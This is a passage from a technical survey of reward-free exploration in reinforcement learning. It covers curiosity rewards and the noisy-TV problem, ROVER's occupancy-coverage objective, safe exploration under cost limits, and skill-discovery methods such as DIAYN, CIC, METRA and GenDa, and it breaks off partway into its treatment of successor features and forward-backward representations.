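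An agent can fall into the same trap without a television. Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for errors in predicting the next state in a version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether a step near the boundary would take it across.

RND resists noise only partly. A screen of static shows a new image each time, and RND rewards unfamiliar images even though its target for each one is fixed. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that RND agents in a maze with a noisy television watched it less when the researchers added a memory of past surprises. Only the version with this memory did better than an agent with no intrinsic reward, and the improvement was moderate. RND's resistance to noise also depends on its input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026)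 tests RND in a grid world where half the cells show random images, giving it either those images or the agent's position, which contains no noise. Nearest-neighbour rewards have a similar weakness, because two images of static can be far apart unless the encoder discards the difference.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, so the reward stops once there is nothing left to learn. Earlier researchers thought this required too much computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a recent version on two kinds of transition between images of digits, one predictable and one random. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier noise-resistant method took about 400 steps, and in the meantime it rewarded the two kinds differently, so an agent would have favoured the random one for a while.

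### Why wide discovery can end in a narrow policy

Suppose we reward an agent in the fork for ending each episode in whichever state it has visited least. It goes to L, then A, then B, then C, and starts again. Its records contain all four end states equally often, so their distribution has an entropy of 2 bits. But whenever training stops, the final policy goes to only one of them, so the entropy of its end states is zero.

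Hazan and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by keeping every policy it has trained. A deep reinforcement learning agent normally keeps only its latest weights, and all the signals above stop rewarding a place once it is familiar. Pratticò and colleagues describe the resulting cycle for RND, in which the agent explores a new region until it becomes predictable and then moves on. While the agent is elsewhere, the predictor gets worse on the regions it has left, so they become rewarding again. Entropy-based methods can cycle in a similar way, because which states are underrepresented changes as data accumulates.

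They demonstrated the effect in a small grid world of 129 states, with a central room and narrow corridors to the rooms around it. Several standard methods visited different regions over the course of training. However, when they took a policy from one point in training and ran it 50 times, it often stayed in a single region.

### ROVER: optimising the coverage of the final policy

Pratticò and colleagues' own method, ROVER, published in June 2026, aims to produce one policy with a broad occupancy. For a finite set of states, it minimises

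$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)^2.$$

The sum of the squared occupancy probabilities is the probability that two independent draws from the occupancy give the same state. With four states, an even spread gives $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, while a spread of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives $0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$.

Minimising this sum also brings the occupancy as close as possible to the uniform distribution. With $N$ states,

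$$\sum_s \Big(d^\pi(s) - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2 = \sum_s d^\pi(s)^2 - \frac{1}{N},$$

and the last term does not depend on the policy. The quantity $-\log_2 \sum_s d^\pi(s)^2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to the most common states. The even spread has 2 bits by either measure. The uneven one has 1.36 bits of ordinary entropy but only 0.94 bits of Rényi entropy.

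For images, ROVER replaces the sum with an average similarity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \iint k(x,y)\, d^\pi(dx)\, d^\pi(dy),$$

where $k(x,y)$ measures how alike two states are in a learned encoding. The agent then has to spread out over states that the encoding treats as different, so the quality of the coverage depends on the encoding.

This objective favours directed movement over aimless movement. Pratticò and colleagues compare two policies on an endless line of squares, one that always steps right and one that steps left or right at random. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first policy's occupancy extends over roughly 100 squares and the second's over roughly 7, because the random walker keeps returning to squares it has already visited.

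In each iteration of ROVER, the agent collects data, updates its encoder, fits a linear model of transitions between encoded states, and adjusts its action probabilities to reduce $\mathcal{J}$. To make this adjustment, the agent uses the linear model to calculate a policy's full discounted occupancy without running the policy. Each update therefore accounts for the places the policy already covers as well as new ones.

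#### The sink state

The model has a dangerous tendency to predict a next state close to the zero vector for any action unlike those in its data. Since ROVER minimises the size of a vector, such actions seem to carry no penalty.

Suppose the agent knows four states and covering them evenly gives a loss of 0.25. A policy that spends a quarter of its time in each of two known states and the other half in unknown territory appears to have a loss of only $2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125$. The agent would therefore stop visiting the other two known states, and if its next batch of data came only from the new region, the model would no longer cover the old one. In a test with no memory of earlier batches, the policy alternated between expanding its coverage and rediscovering the first few rooms.

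ROVER adds an imaginary sink state that the agent can never leave. It assigns any part of a prediction that the data does not support to this sink, and a share $m$ of the occupancy there adds a penalty of $\varepsilon^2 m^2$. In the example $m$ is 0.5, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the adventurous policy has a total penalty of $0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375$, and the agent stays in its four states. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the total is about 0.19, and the agent chooses the adventurous policy. The designer therefore controls how readily the agent explores unfamiliar states by choosing $\varepsilon$.

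#### What the experiments show

In a maze and in a row of five rooms, ROVER visited every state with fewer samples than the other methods. Its final policy, run afterwards, visited every state again with about a tenth of the samples. The pretraining needed to reach at least 95% of the states within 20 episodes grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, from 2,800 steps for 43 states to 10,800 steps for 153.

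Pratticò and colleagues also tested the final policies in a U-shaped maze where the agent pushes a ball. They trained each method nine times and measured the percentage of the maze that its final policy covered over 50 runs. State marginal matching (SMM) also aims for even occupancy, and contrastive intrinsic control (CIC) learns a set of skills.

| Method | Coverage from images | Coverage from position and velocity |
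|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Random actions | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| APT with ICM features | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| SMM | 25.2% | 60.1% |
| RND | 23.6% | 47.7% |
| CIC | 20.5% | 82.0% |
| Hazan and colleagues' method | 17.5% | 19.9% |

Random actions covered more than every method except ROVER when agents used images, and more than every method except ROVER and CIC when they used positions. Most of the other methods therefore trained policies that covered less than an untrained agent would. ROVER's lead over random actions is only 5 to 7 points, and its lead over CIC with positions is smaller than the variation between training runs. The results are stronger evidence that the other methods produce narrow policies than that ROVER explores exceptionally well.

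The data ROVER collects can also be useful for offline learning. CQL, an offline algorithm that is cautious about actions rarely found in the data, learned from ROVER's data a policy that reached a goal in the farthest of the five rooms in 26 steps. With data from any other method, its policy hit the 300-step limit. A less cautious algorithm did better on distant goals with CIC's data, which covered the rooms more evenly. When the task rewarded the agent continuously for approaching the goal, ROVER's pretrained policy gave no significant advantage, though its pretrained encoder still sped up learning from images.

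All of these environments are small, and the agent chooses among four actions. Calculating the occupancy also takes a lot of computation as the data grows, so larger problems will require approximations.

### When exploration cannot be undone

In the fork, an agent that maximises coverage enters L in a quarter of its episodes and then cannot reach A, B or C until the next reset, whereas an agent that seeks empowered states always goes right. Without resets, the coverage agent has a one-in-four chance of getting stuck in L on its first move. The entropy objective does not account for whether there are resets, since a 25% chance of ending in L counts the same whether or not another episode follows.

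Burda and colleagues let their agent's intrinsic return continue past "game over", reasoning that the real penalty for dying in a game is having to play through familiar parts again. A player who feared every death might never try a difficult jump towards a secret room. Agents trained this way found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. But once RND agents had collected all the rewards they knew how to get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states remain novel because they are hard to reach alive. This design choice depends on the game resetting after a death, and a physical robot with the same habit could destroy itself.

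In the same game, an agent can also lose options by using its keys too early. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent has to open two doors at the end, so it must leave two easier doors shut. The RND agent rarely did this, because opening a nearby door gave an immediate reward and the intrinsic reward for saving a key was too small.

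A permanent choice can also keep the agent from learning something. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with two modes, one of which the agent must select at the start and can't change. Inspection mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play mode leaves the display on, showing random digits and colours, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. Over a long enough run, the count-based reward they studied and rewards for surprising observations both favour play mode. Empowerment does too, because the agent's buttons affect the digits. Rewarding the agent for information about which kind of machine it is dealing with favours inspection mode, as long as later rewards count for less.

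*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) proposes SWEET, a framework that restrains coverage by limiting the harm the agent may do. The agent receives no reward, but it knows how much harm each action does in each state. It starts with a baseline policy known to be safe, such as the existing rules for running a mobile phone network, and must keep the expected harm in every episode below a limit $\tau$.

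At first the agent stays close to the baseline. As its model improves, it estimates each policy's cost pessimistically, adding a margin for model error to the predicted cost. Among the policies whose estimate is within the limit, it follows the one with the most uncertain predictions, with a few random actions mixed in. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy stays within the limit in every episode, and that the agent can still prepare for any later reward with about as much data as unrestricted methods need.

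Their proof relies on mixing policies. The agent can learn about a policy that is too risky to follow all the time by following it in a small share of episodes and the baseline in the rest. Suppose that in the fork entering L has a cost of 1, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the baseline always goes right. The agent may enter L in up to a tenth of its episodes. If it divides the rest equally between A, B and C, the end-state entropy is 1.90 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits of full coverage.

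However, $\tau$ limits only a policy's average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. That is acceptable for costs like excess power consumption, which a network operator can tolerate occasionally, but not if a single visit to L would wreck the robot. Someone also has to know in advance that L is dangerous to give it a cost.

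## Skill discovery: learning many behaviours that can be told apart

Coverage methods can explore a whole environment and still finish with a policy that goes to only one part of it. Skill discovery tries to avoid this by training a single policy to behave differently for each skill code. The policy's reward during pretraining depends on how easily an observer could work out the code from the states the agent visits.

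### Guessing the code

At the start of each episode, the agent draws a code $z$ at random, for example a number from 1 to 50, and keeps it until the episode ends. A classifier network takes the states the agent visited and assigns a probability to each code. The classifier then learns from the true code, and the policy's reward rises with the probability the classifier gave that code. The policy and classifier cooperate, and *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli et al., 2021) compares them to players in a communication game, where the policy sends a message by moving around and the classifier decodes it.

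*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) introduced a version in which the classifier is given the agent's start and end states. *Diversity is All You Need*, or DIAYN (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), applies the classifier to every state along the way.

The reward comes from the mutual information between state and code:

$$I(s;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

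Here $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that an agent found in state $s$ is following code $z$. Calculating it would require knowing how often every skill visits $s$, so the classifier's estimate $q(z \mid s)$ takes its place. This can only lower the result, because the difference is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative:

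$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,q(z \mid s)\big)\big].$$

The first term is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. To raise it, the policy maximises the reward

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With four equally likely codes and logarithms to base 2, the reward is 2 bits when the classifier is certain and right, and zero when it gives each code a probability of 1/4. If it gives the true code a probability of only 1/100, the reward is about −4.6 bits. Strouse and colleagues convert the average reward $r$ into an effective number of skills, $2^{r}$, so an average of 2 bits corresponds to four skills.

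When all codes are equally likely, $-\log p(z)$ is a constant, but Eysenbach and colleagues keep it because the reward would never be positive without it. An agent that could end the episode early would then do best to end it at once. With the constant included, an agent whose classifier does better than chance gets positive reward for continuing the episode.

The two methods also differ in how they draw codes. Gregor and colleagues let the agent learn to draw some codes more often than others. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on a simulated running robot, the agent soon drew only a handful of codes, because the most distinctive skills came up most often and so got most of the practice. DIAYN draws all codes equally often. It also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can:

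$$\max_\pi\; I(s;z) + H(a \mid s, z).$$

A skill that moves randomly but must stay recognisable has to keep some distance from the other skills, or a random move might take it into states they visit. With this objective and no task reward, the running robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.

As with empowerment, randomness that the agent cannot control adds nothing to the mutual information. Gregor and colleagues showed an agent images of two handwritten digits. Its actions raised or lowered the value of either digit, but the environment picked a random picture of each. There were $60{,}000^2$ possible images but only 100 pairs of values, and the agent learned to reach about 99.5 distinguishable outcomes. The experiment used a variant without a separate code, in which the second network guesses the individual actions from the final image. *Variational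 Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later found that this variant has a biased reward that keeps it from reaching maximum empowerment.

### Skills in the fork

If the agent in the fork example has four codes, each leading to a different end state, a classifier given only the final state can always identify the code. The reward then reaches 2 bits, which is also the start state's empowerment over two moves. Adding more codes would not increase the reward. With eight, for example, two codes would share each end state, the classifier would give each a probability of 1/2, and the reward would again be $3 - 1 = 2$ bits.

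One of the four skills is "go to L". The objective treats it like the others, so the agent spends a quarter of its pretraining episodes in L and can later go there on request, unlike an agent that seeks empowered states. The skill-learning agent learns all four skills, but its training doesn't teach it to prefer R to L.

If the classifier also receives the intermediate state, as in DIAYN, skills earn less reward at R than at L. Three skills pass through R, so a perfect classifier gives each of them a probability of 1/3 there, and the reward is only 0.42 bits. The skill that goes to L gets 2 bits for each of its two moves. The reward is therefore low at the hub that leaves the most outcomes open, because the skills are hard to tell apart there. The three skills still go through R because going to L would make them indistinguishable from the skill that already goes there. Eysenbach and colleagues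 found the same pattern in a small environment where a hallway leads to a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway, where they earned little, and spread out in the room.

### Why the agent need not travel

Suppose the agent in the fork has only two codes. It gets the maximum reward of 1 bit if one code leads to L and the other to A, and then it has no reason to visit B or C. The same thing normally happens in real environments, because they have far more states than the agent has codes.

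The skills can also be nearly identical. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor 101 squares long, again with two codes. If it steps one square left for one code and one square right for the other, the classifier is always right and the reward is 1 bit, the same as for walking to opposite ends of the corridor. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to tell skills apart, which is one reason they reward random actions. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, describe the extreme case, in which each skill visits a single state that the others avoid. Their method adds a second reward for states that are new to the skill in use, so that each skill covers more states before the objective separates them again.

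Some of DIAYN's early success may have come from the way its test environments ended episodes. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested DIAYN on a one-legged hopping robot in two simulators. In one, the episode ended when the robot lost its balance. There, DIAYN's skills did better on the hopping task than an agent trained with ICM, the curiosity method based on prediction error, but a constant reward of 1 per step did better still. In the other simulator, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and both DIAYN and the constant reward achieved almost nothing. DIAYN's reward is usually positive, so when a fall ends the episode, DIAYN, like the constant reward, encourages the robot to stay upright, which is part of the hopping task.

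### A classifier that punishes exploration

New states cause a separate problem, which Gregor and colleagues noticed in 2016. Suppose four skills each occupy a corner of one room and earn 2 bits apiece. The first time a skill goes through the door, the classifier has no data about the next room. If it gives every code a probability of 1/4, the reward drops to zero, and if it confidently predicts the wrong code, the reward is negative. The policy learns to stay in the first room, even though leaving would allow more skills.

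Strouse and colleagues point out that a classifier can be unsure for two reasons. If several skills visit the same state, more data will not help and the policy should change. If the state is new, the classifier only needs to see it more often. Their method, DISDAIN, separates these cases by training $N$ classifiers with different initial weights and paying a bonus for their disagreement:

$$r_{\text{DISDAIN}} = H\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(z \mid s)\Big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big[q_i(z \mid s)\big].$$

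Suppose there are two classifiers. If one assigns 100% probability to code 1 and the other assigns 100% to code 2, their average prediction is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so the bonus is 1 bit. If both classifiers assign 50% to each code, the average is the same, but each individual prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus is zero. The bonus shrinks as the classifiers are trained on more data and their predictions converge.

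Strouse and colleagues tested this in a grid world of four connected rooms, where an agent could learn at most 103 skills. Without a bonus, agents never learned more than 30 and barely left the first room. With the DISDAIN bonus, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. A bonus for rarely visited squares worked about as well here, but counting visits is impractical when observations are images. On 57 Atari games, DISDAIN raised the effective number of skills, while a bonus from random network distillation did not help significantly at any weight tested.

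### CIC: rewarding variety directly

DISDAIN keeps the classifier's reward and corrects it. Laskin and colleagues go further and stop using it to train the policy. Their method, contrastive intrinsic control (CIC), starts from the other way of writing the mutual information:

$$I(\tau; z) = H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z), \qquad \tau = (s, s').$$

In DIAYN, the first term is the entropy of the codes, which is fixed when the codes are equally likely. In CIC, it is the entropy of the transitions $\tau$ between one state and the next, so the agent can raise it only by behaving in more varied ways. CIC estimates this entropy from nearest neighbours, as APT does. The second term favours codes that each produce predictable transitions. CIC estimates it by training two encoders, one for transitions and one for codes, to identify which transition in a batch goes with a given code.

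This contrastive test works with much richer codes than an ordinary classifier does. CIC did best with codes of 64 numbers, and with codes of fewer than 10 numbers it was no better than methods like DIAYN.

Laskin and colleagues tried four rewards and found that the entropy term alone worked best, with an average normalised score of 0.78 on eight walking tasks. Adding the classifier's output lowered the score to 0.62, while a version that used the classifier's uncertainty scored 0.77, effectively tied with entropy alone. The contrastive test is still essential because it shapes the encoding in which CIC measures distances, and in one experiment the policy collapsed without it. But the entropy term doesn't directly reward the policy for following its code, so CIC is closer to a coverage method with a skill code attached than the formula suggests.

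### METRA: making distance count

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) attributes the small-differences problem to mutual information itself. Mutual information depends on how much the skills' states overlap, not on how far apart they are, so both behaviours in the corridor earn 1 bit. Novelty rewards have the opposite weakness on a complex robot, because an agent can spend all its time finding new combinations of joint angles and never cross the room.

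They replace mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure,

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)\,p(z)\big).$$

The Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability must move and how far. Here it compares the real pairings of states and codes with random pairings. The distance between two states is the minimum number of steps from one to the other, so the method can use it with camera images, where comparing pixels would mean little.

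After some simplification, METRA trains an encoder $\phi$, which turns each state into a few numbers, and a policy that receives a direction $z$ in the encoded space:

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\!\top} z\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert_2 \le 1$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$ one step apart. The term for each step is the policy's reward, and it measures progress in the direction $z$. Over an episode the terms add up to $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, the total progress from start to finish.

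The constraint requires that two states $n$ steps apart be at most $n$ apart in the encoded space. Without it, the encoder could increase the reward by scaling up all its outputs, even if the agent moved no further. In the corridor with the constraint, stepping one square left or right earns at most 1 per episode, while walking to the ends can earn 50.

METRA alternates between training the encoder and training the policy. It enforces the constraint with a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises when encoded steps are longer than the limit and falls when they are shorter.

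In the fork, METRA does not separate A, B and C unless the code has more than one dimension. Suppose the code is a single number, either +1 or −1. The best encoding puts L at −1, the start at 0, R at 1, and A, B and C all at 2. One skill then goes to L and the other to A, B or C, for an average score of 1.5. Skills for A and B would score only 1. METRA therefore finds the longest route through the environment, which runs from L through the start and R to A, B or C.

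In this encoding, L is one step from the start, although an agent in L can never return. Distance in METRA's encoded space is the same in both directions, so it cannot exceed the shorter of the two journeys, and METRA does not distinguish a dead end from a place the agent can leave. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge this problem and suggest an asymmetric distance for environments where many moves are hard to reverse.

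Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. On two simulated robots, the agent could read joint positions and velocities directly. On a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen, it saw only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid in a variety of directions from images. On the simpler four-legged "ant", whose state is 29 numbers, the novelty methods mostly made the robot move chaotically and did not cover the floor, even though the comparison favoured them by counting every place they had visited at any time during training. METRA also covered more ground than the other skill-discovery methods in most of the environments.

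### Contrastive successor features

It is unclear whether METRA works because it abandoned mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) found that what METRA optimises in practice differs from its stated objective. Enforcing the constraint for every pair of neighbouring states would require a multiplier for each pair, but METRA uses a single multiplier, so the constraint holds only on average. After long training on the ant, the mean squared length of an encoded step was 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied widely and many exceeded the limit.

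With an average constraint, the encoder's objective closely resembles a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions:

$$I(s,s';z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi^{\top} z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta\phi^{\top} z'}\Big], \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

The first term rewards encoded steps that point along the agent's own code. The second subtracts their match with randomly drawn codes $z'$. For short steps, this second term grows roughly with the square of the step's length, so it restrains the encoder much as METRA's constraint does. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's encoder objective with this bound, coverage on the ant stayed the same.

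Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains the encoder on the bound and the policy on the first term alone. It also changes how the agent estimates future reward. An ordinary critic predicts a single number, but CSF predicts the whole vector of expected future movement,

$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

and the value of an action is $\psi(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. Across six environments, CSF did about as well as METRA with fewer moving parts, though METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

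Zheng and colleagues conclude that mutual information can still produce strong skill-learning methods. Their experiments support this for the encoder but not for the policy. CSF failed to discover skills when they added the second term to the policy's reward to make it a true mutual-information objective. That term penalises long steps in the encoded space, so it discourages travel. Replacing the score $\Delta\phi^{\top} z$ with other functions of the states and the code also ruined performance, even though those functions give valid bounds on the same mutual information. Much of CSF's success therefore comes from rewarding movement in a direction.

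### Outdated labels and unfamiliar places

METRA and CSF need a lot of experience, and the skills they learn can fail when the agent starts somewhere new. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, July 2026) addresses both problems with GenDa, a method that builds on METRA.

The first problem comes from reusing old data. The agent stores each episode with the code it was following and trains on it many times, but the meaning of a code changes during training. Suppose the code (1, 0) sends a humanoid north early on and east later. The memory then contains northward and eastward walks with the same label, and the encoder has to learn from both. Training more on each piece of data usually makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but it made the older methods unstable because they fitted the outdated labels more closely.

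GenDa discards the old label and asks which code would describe the episode now:

$$z_{\text{relabel}} = \frac{\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0) \rVert}.$$

This is the direction from the first state to the last under a slowly updated copy of the current encoder, which keeps the labels from changing abruptly. The northward walk gets the code that now corresponds to north. To train the policy, GenDa mixes these labels with some of the original ones and with labels for shorter stretches of an episode, so that the policy can learn several skills from a single walk.

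Relabelling creates a new danger. Because the encoder now produces its own labels, it could make every episode point in the same direction and always be right. The original labels prevented this, since the agent drew them evenly from all directions. GenDa adds a term to the encoder's loss that is large when the episodes in a batch point the same way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \sum_{j \ne i} e^{v_i^{\top} v_j},$$

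where $v_i$ is the direction of episode $i$ and $B$ is the number of episodes in the batch.

The second problem is that the policy's input includes the robot's absolute position. During pretraining every episode begins at the same point, so the policy can learn "walk east" as a sequence of movements tied to particular coordinates. When Park, Oh and colleagues moved METRA's humanoid to another starting point, the same skill code produced a different path.

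GenDa therefore restricts what the policy sees. A second encoder produces a summary $\ell$ of the state and maximises

$$I(\ell; s) - I(\ell; \phi(s)).$$

The summary should contain as much information about the state as possible, except what $\phi$ already captures. Position takes many steps to change, so METRA's encoder tends to represent it, which leaves the summary with information such as the pose of the limbs. The policy acts on the summary and the code, so its behaviour for a skill such as "walk east" depends less on where the robot is.

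To measure the gains, Park, Oh and colleagues froze the skills and trained a controller that chose a new code every 25 steps, with a reward only for reaching a goal. Some of the resulting success rates, averaged over four runs, are:

| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
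| Four-legged robot, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged robot, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, random start | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid seen by camera, random start | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

METRA does as well as GenDa when the four-legged robot starts from the usual place, but is almost useless when it starts elsewhere. The dog's body is so complex that the older methods learned hardly any useful skills even from the usual start. GenDa also needed less pretraining. After 2 million steps, a fifth of the full amount, its humanoid already scored higher than CSF or METRA on all four humanoid tasks that used joint readings.

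Removing one component at a time shows that relabelling and the restricted input solve different problems. Without relabelling, the four-legged robot failed to learn useful skills efficiently. Without the restricted input, it covered as much ground in pretraining but did badly from random starts. High coverage during pretraining therefore does not guarantee skills that work elsewhere. The restricted input also helped the robot keep 81% of its coverage when the camera showed plain background colours never seen in training, compared with 41% without the restriction.

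### Using the skills

Once someone reveals a reward, an agent with only a few skills can try them all. In the fork, an agent with four skills identifies the rewarded state after at most three episodes, because if the first three skills fail, the fourth must reach it. Eysenbach and colleagues report that choosing the best skill often earns a high reward on standard tasks.

An agent can't try every skill when the skill code has many dimensions. In the robot benchmark, CIC has 4,000 steps to choose a code, which is only four episodes. It sets all 64 numbers in the code to the same value and tries values between 0 and 1, so it searches a single line through a 64-dimensional space. It then fixes the best code and fine-tunes the policy's weights for the remaining 96,000 steps. With this procedure, CIC scored 79% higher than the next-best skill method and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the best of the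 non-skill methods tested. However, comparisons between families of methods depend heavily on the benchmark.

Fine-tuning DIAYN skills can also speed up learning. For each of three robots, Eysenbach and colleagues continued training the best skill with the task reward, and all three learned faster than from random weights. Their comparison does not count the pretraining time. That is reasonable if one pretrained agent serves many tasks or if only the reward is hard to obtain, for example because a person has to judge each attempt.

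A controller that switches between skills can solve tasks that no single skill solves. With DIAYN's skills, a controller that chose a skill every 10 steps made the running robot jump hurdles, and one that chose every 100 steps guided the ant through five waypoints in order. Standard algorithms without skills did poorly on both tasks. METRA's frozen skills gave the best or nearly the best results on five such tasks. METRA can also reach a goal state $g$ without a trained controller by setting the code to the direction of $\phi(g) - \phi(s)$.

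The classifier can also be used to imitate an expert, by finding the skill most likely to have produced the expert's recorded states. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to imitate a robot standing upright, flipping and falling on its face. The method failed on a handstand, presumably because no skill came close to one.

### Choosing what counts as different

Whether two behaviours count as different depends on what the method compares, and people choose much of what it compares. DIAYN learned skills for the ant without such guidance, but Eysenbach and colleagues also tried a version in which the classifier saw only the ant's centre of mass. The skills then had to differ in where the ant went, and the controller did better on the waypoint task. This choice was sensible, but the designers already knew that the task would require the ant to travel.

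METRA replaces this choice with a general rule that two states are different if it takes many steps to get from one to the other. Its experiments still depended on human choices. Park, Rybkin and Levine coloured the floor so that the robot could tell its location from images, gave the ant and the humanoid two-dimensional codes, and measured success by the area of floor covered. An agent that discovered thousands of leg positions while staying in one place would score badly on this measure, though it might be better prepared for a task that required posing its legs.

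METRA's objective favours tasks that take many steps, such as crossing a room, over tasks that take few, such as turning a screw slightly. Park, Oh and colleagues name this preference as a limitation of GenDa, which inherits the objective. Rewarding large movements makes it harder to learn the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

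## Zero-shot methods: turning a revealed reward directly into a policy

An agent with a set of learned skills still has to search for the right one when a reward appears. Zero-shot methods instead compute a policy directly from the reward. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot agent as one that turns a new reward into a good policy at once, with only elementary computation and no further planning or learning. In principle, an agent could learn the best policy for every possible reward in advance, to some precision. Practical methods instead exploit what different tasks in the same environment have in common.

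### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from rewards that are weighted sums of features, where a feature is any number the agent can compute from its situation. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ lists the weights, then $r(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

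$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The reward at every step uses the same weights $w$, so the expected return is $Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$. The agent can learn $\psi^{\pi}$ before any reward is specified and later evaluate the policy with one multiplication per feature.

Suppose the house robot uses a discount factor of 0.9 and can reach the bedroom only through the kitchen. The first feature is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 in the bedroom and 0 elsewhere. The kitchen policy goes from the hallway to the kitchen and stays there, so its successor features are (9, 0). The bedroom policy spends one step in the kitchen and then stays in the bedroom, which gives (0.9, 8.1).

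| Reward per step in kitchen, bedroom | Return of kitchen policy | Return of bedroom policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2 | 9 | 17.1 |
| −1, 1 | −9 | 7.2 |
| −1, −1 | −9 | −9 |

The robot can fill in this table without moving. In the last row, it would do best to stay in the hallway, but neither policy does this. Barreto and colleagues' generalised policy improvement can still produce this behaviour. In each state, the agent considers every action followed by every policy it knows, and takes the action with the highest value. Waiting one step in the hallway and then following either policy has value 0.9 × −9 = −8.1, which is better than −9 for leaving at once. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the robot never leaves and its return is 0. If the values are exact, the combined policy is never worse than any of the policies it draws on.

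Later versions train a single network on an endless supply of random weight vectors $z$. For each one, the network learns a policy $\pi_z$ that maximises the reward $\phi(s)^{\top} z$, along with that policy's successor features. Researchers call a network that holds such a family of policies a behavioural foundation model. When a real reward arrives, the agent finds the weights that reproduce it best on stored states, usually by least squares:

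$$z_r = \arg\min_z\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)^{\top} z)^2\big].$$

It then follows $\pi_{z_r}$. The vector $z_r$ is the task vector, and finding it is called task inference.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features depend on a good choice of features. Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of learning these features, and several gave inconsistent results. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the forward-backward method (FB), which learns the features and the policies together.

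FB has two networks, each of which outputs $d$ numbers. The forward network, $f(s,a,z)$, summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The backward network, $b(s')$, summarises the possible routes to a state $s'$, in the description given by *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Training makes their product approximate a ratio:

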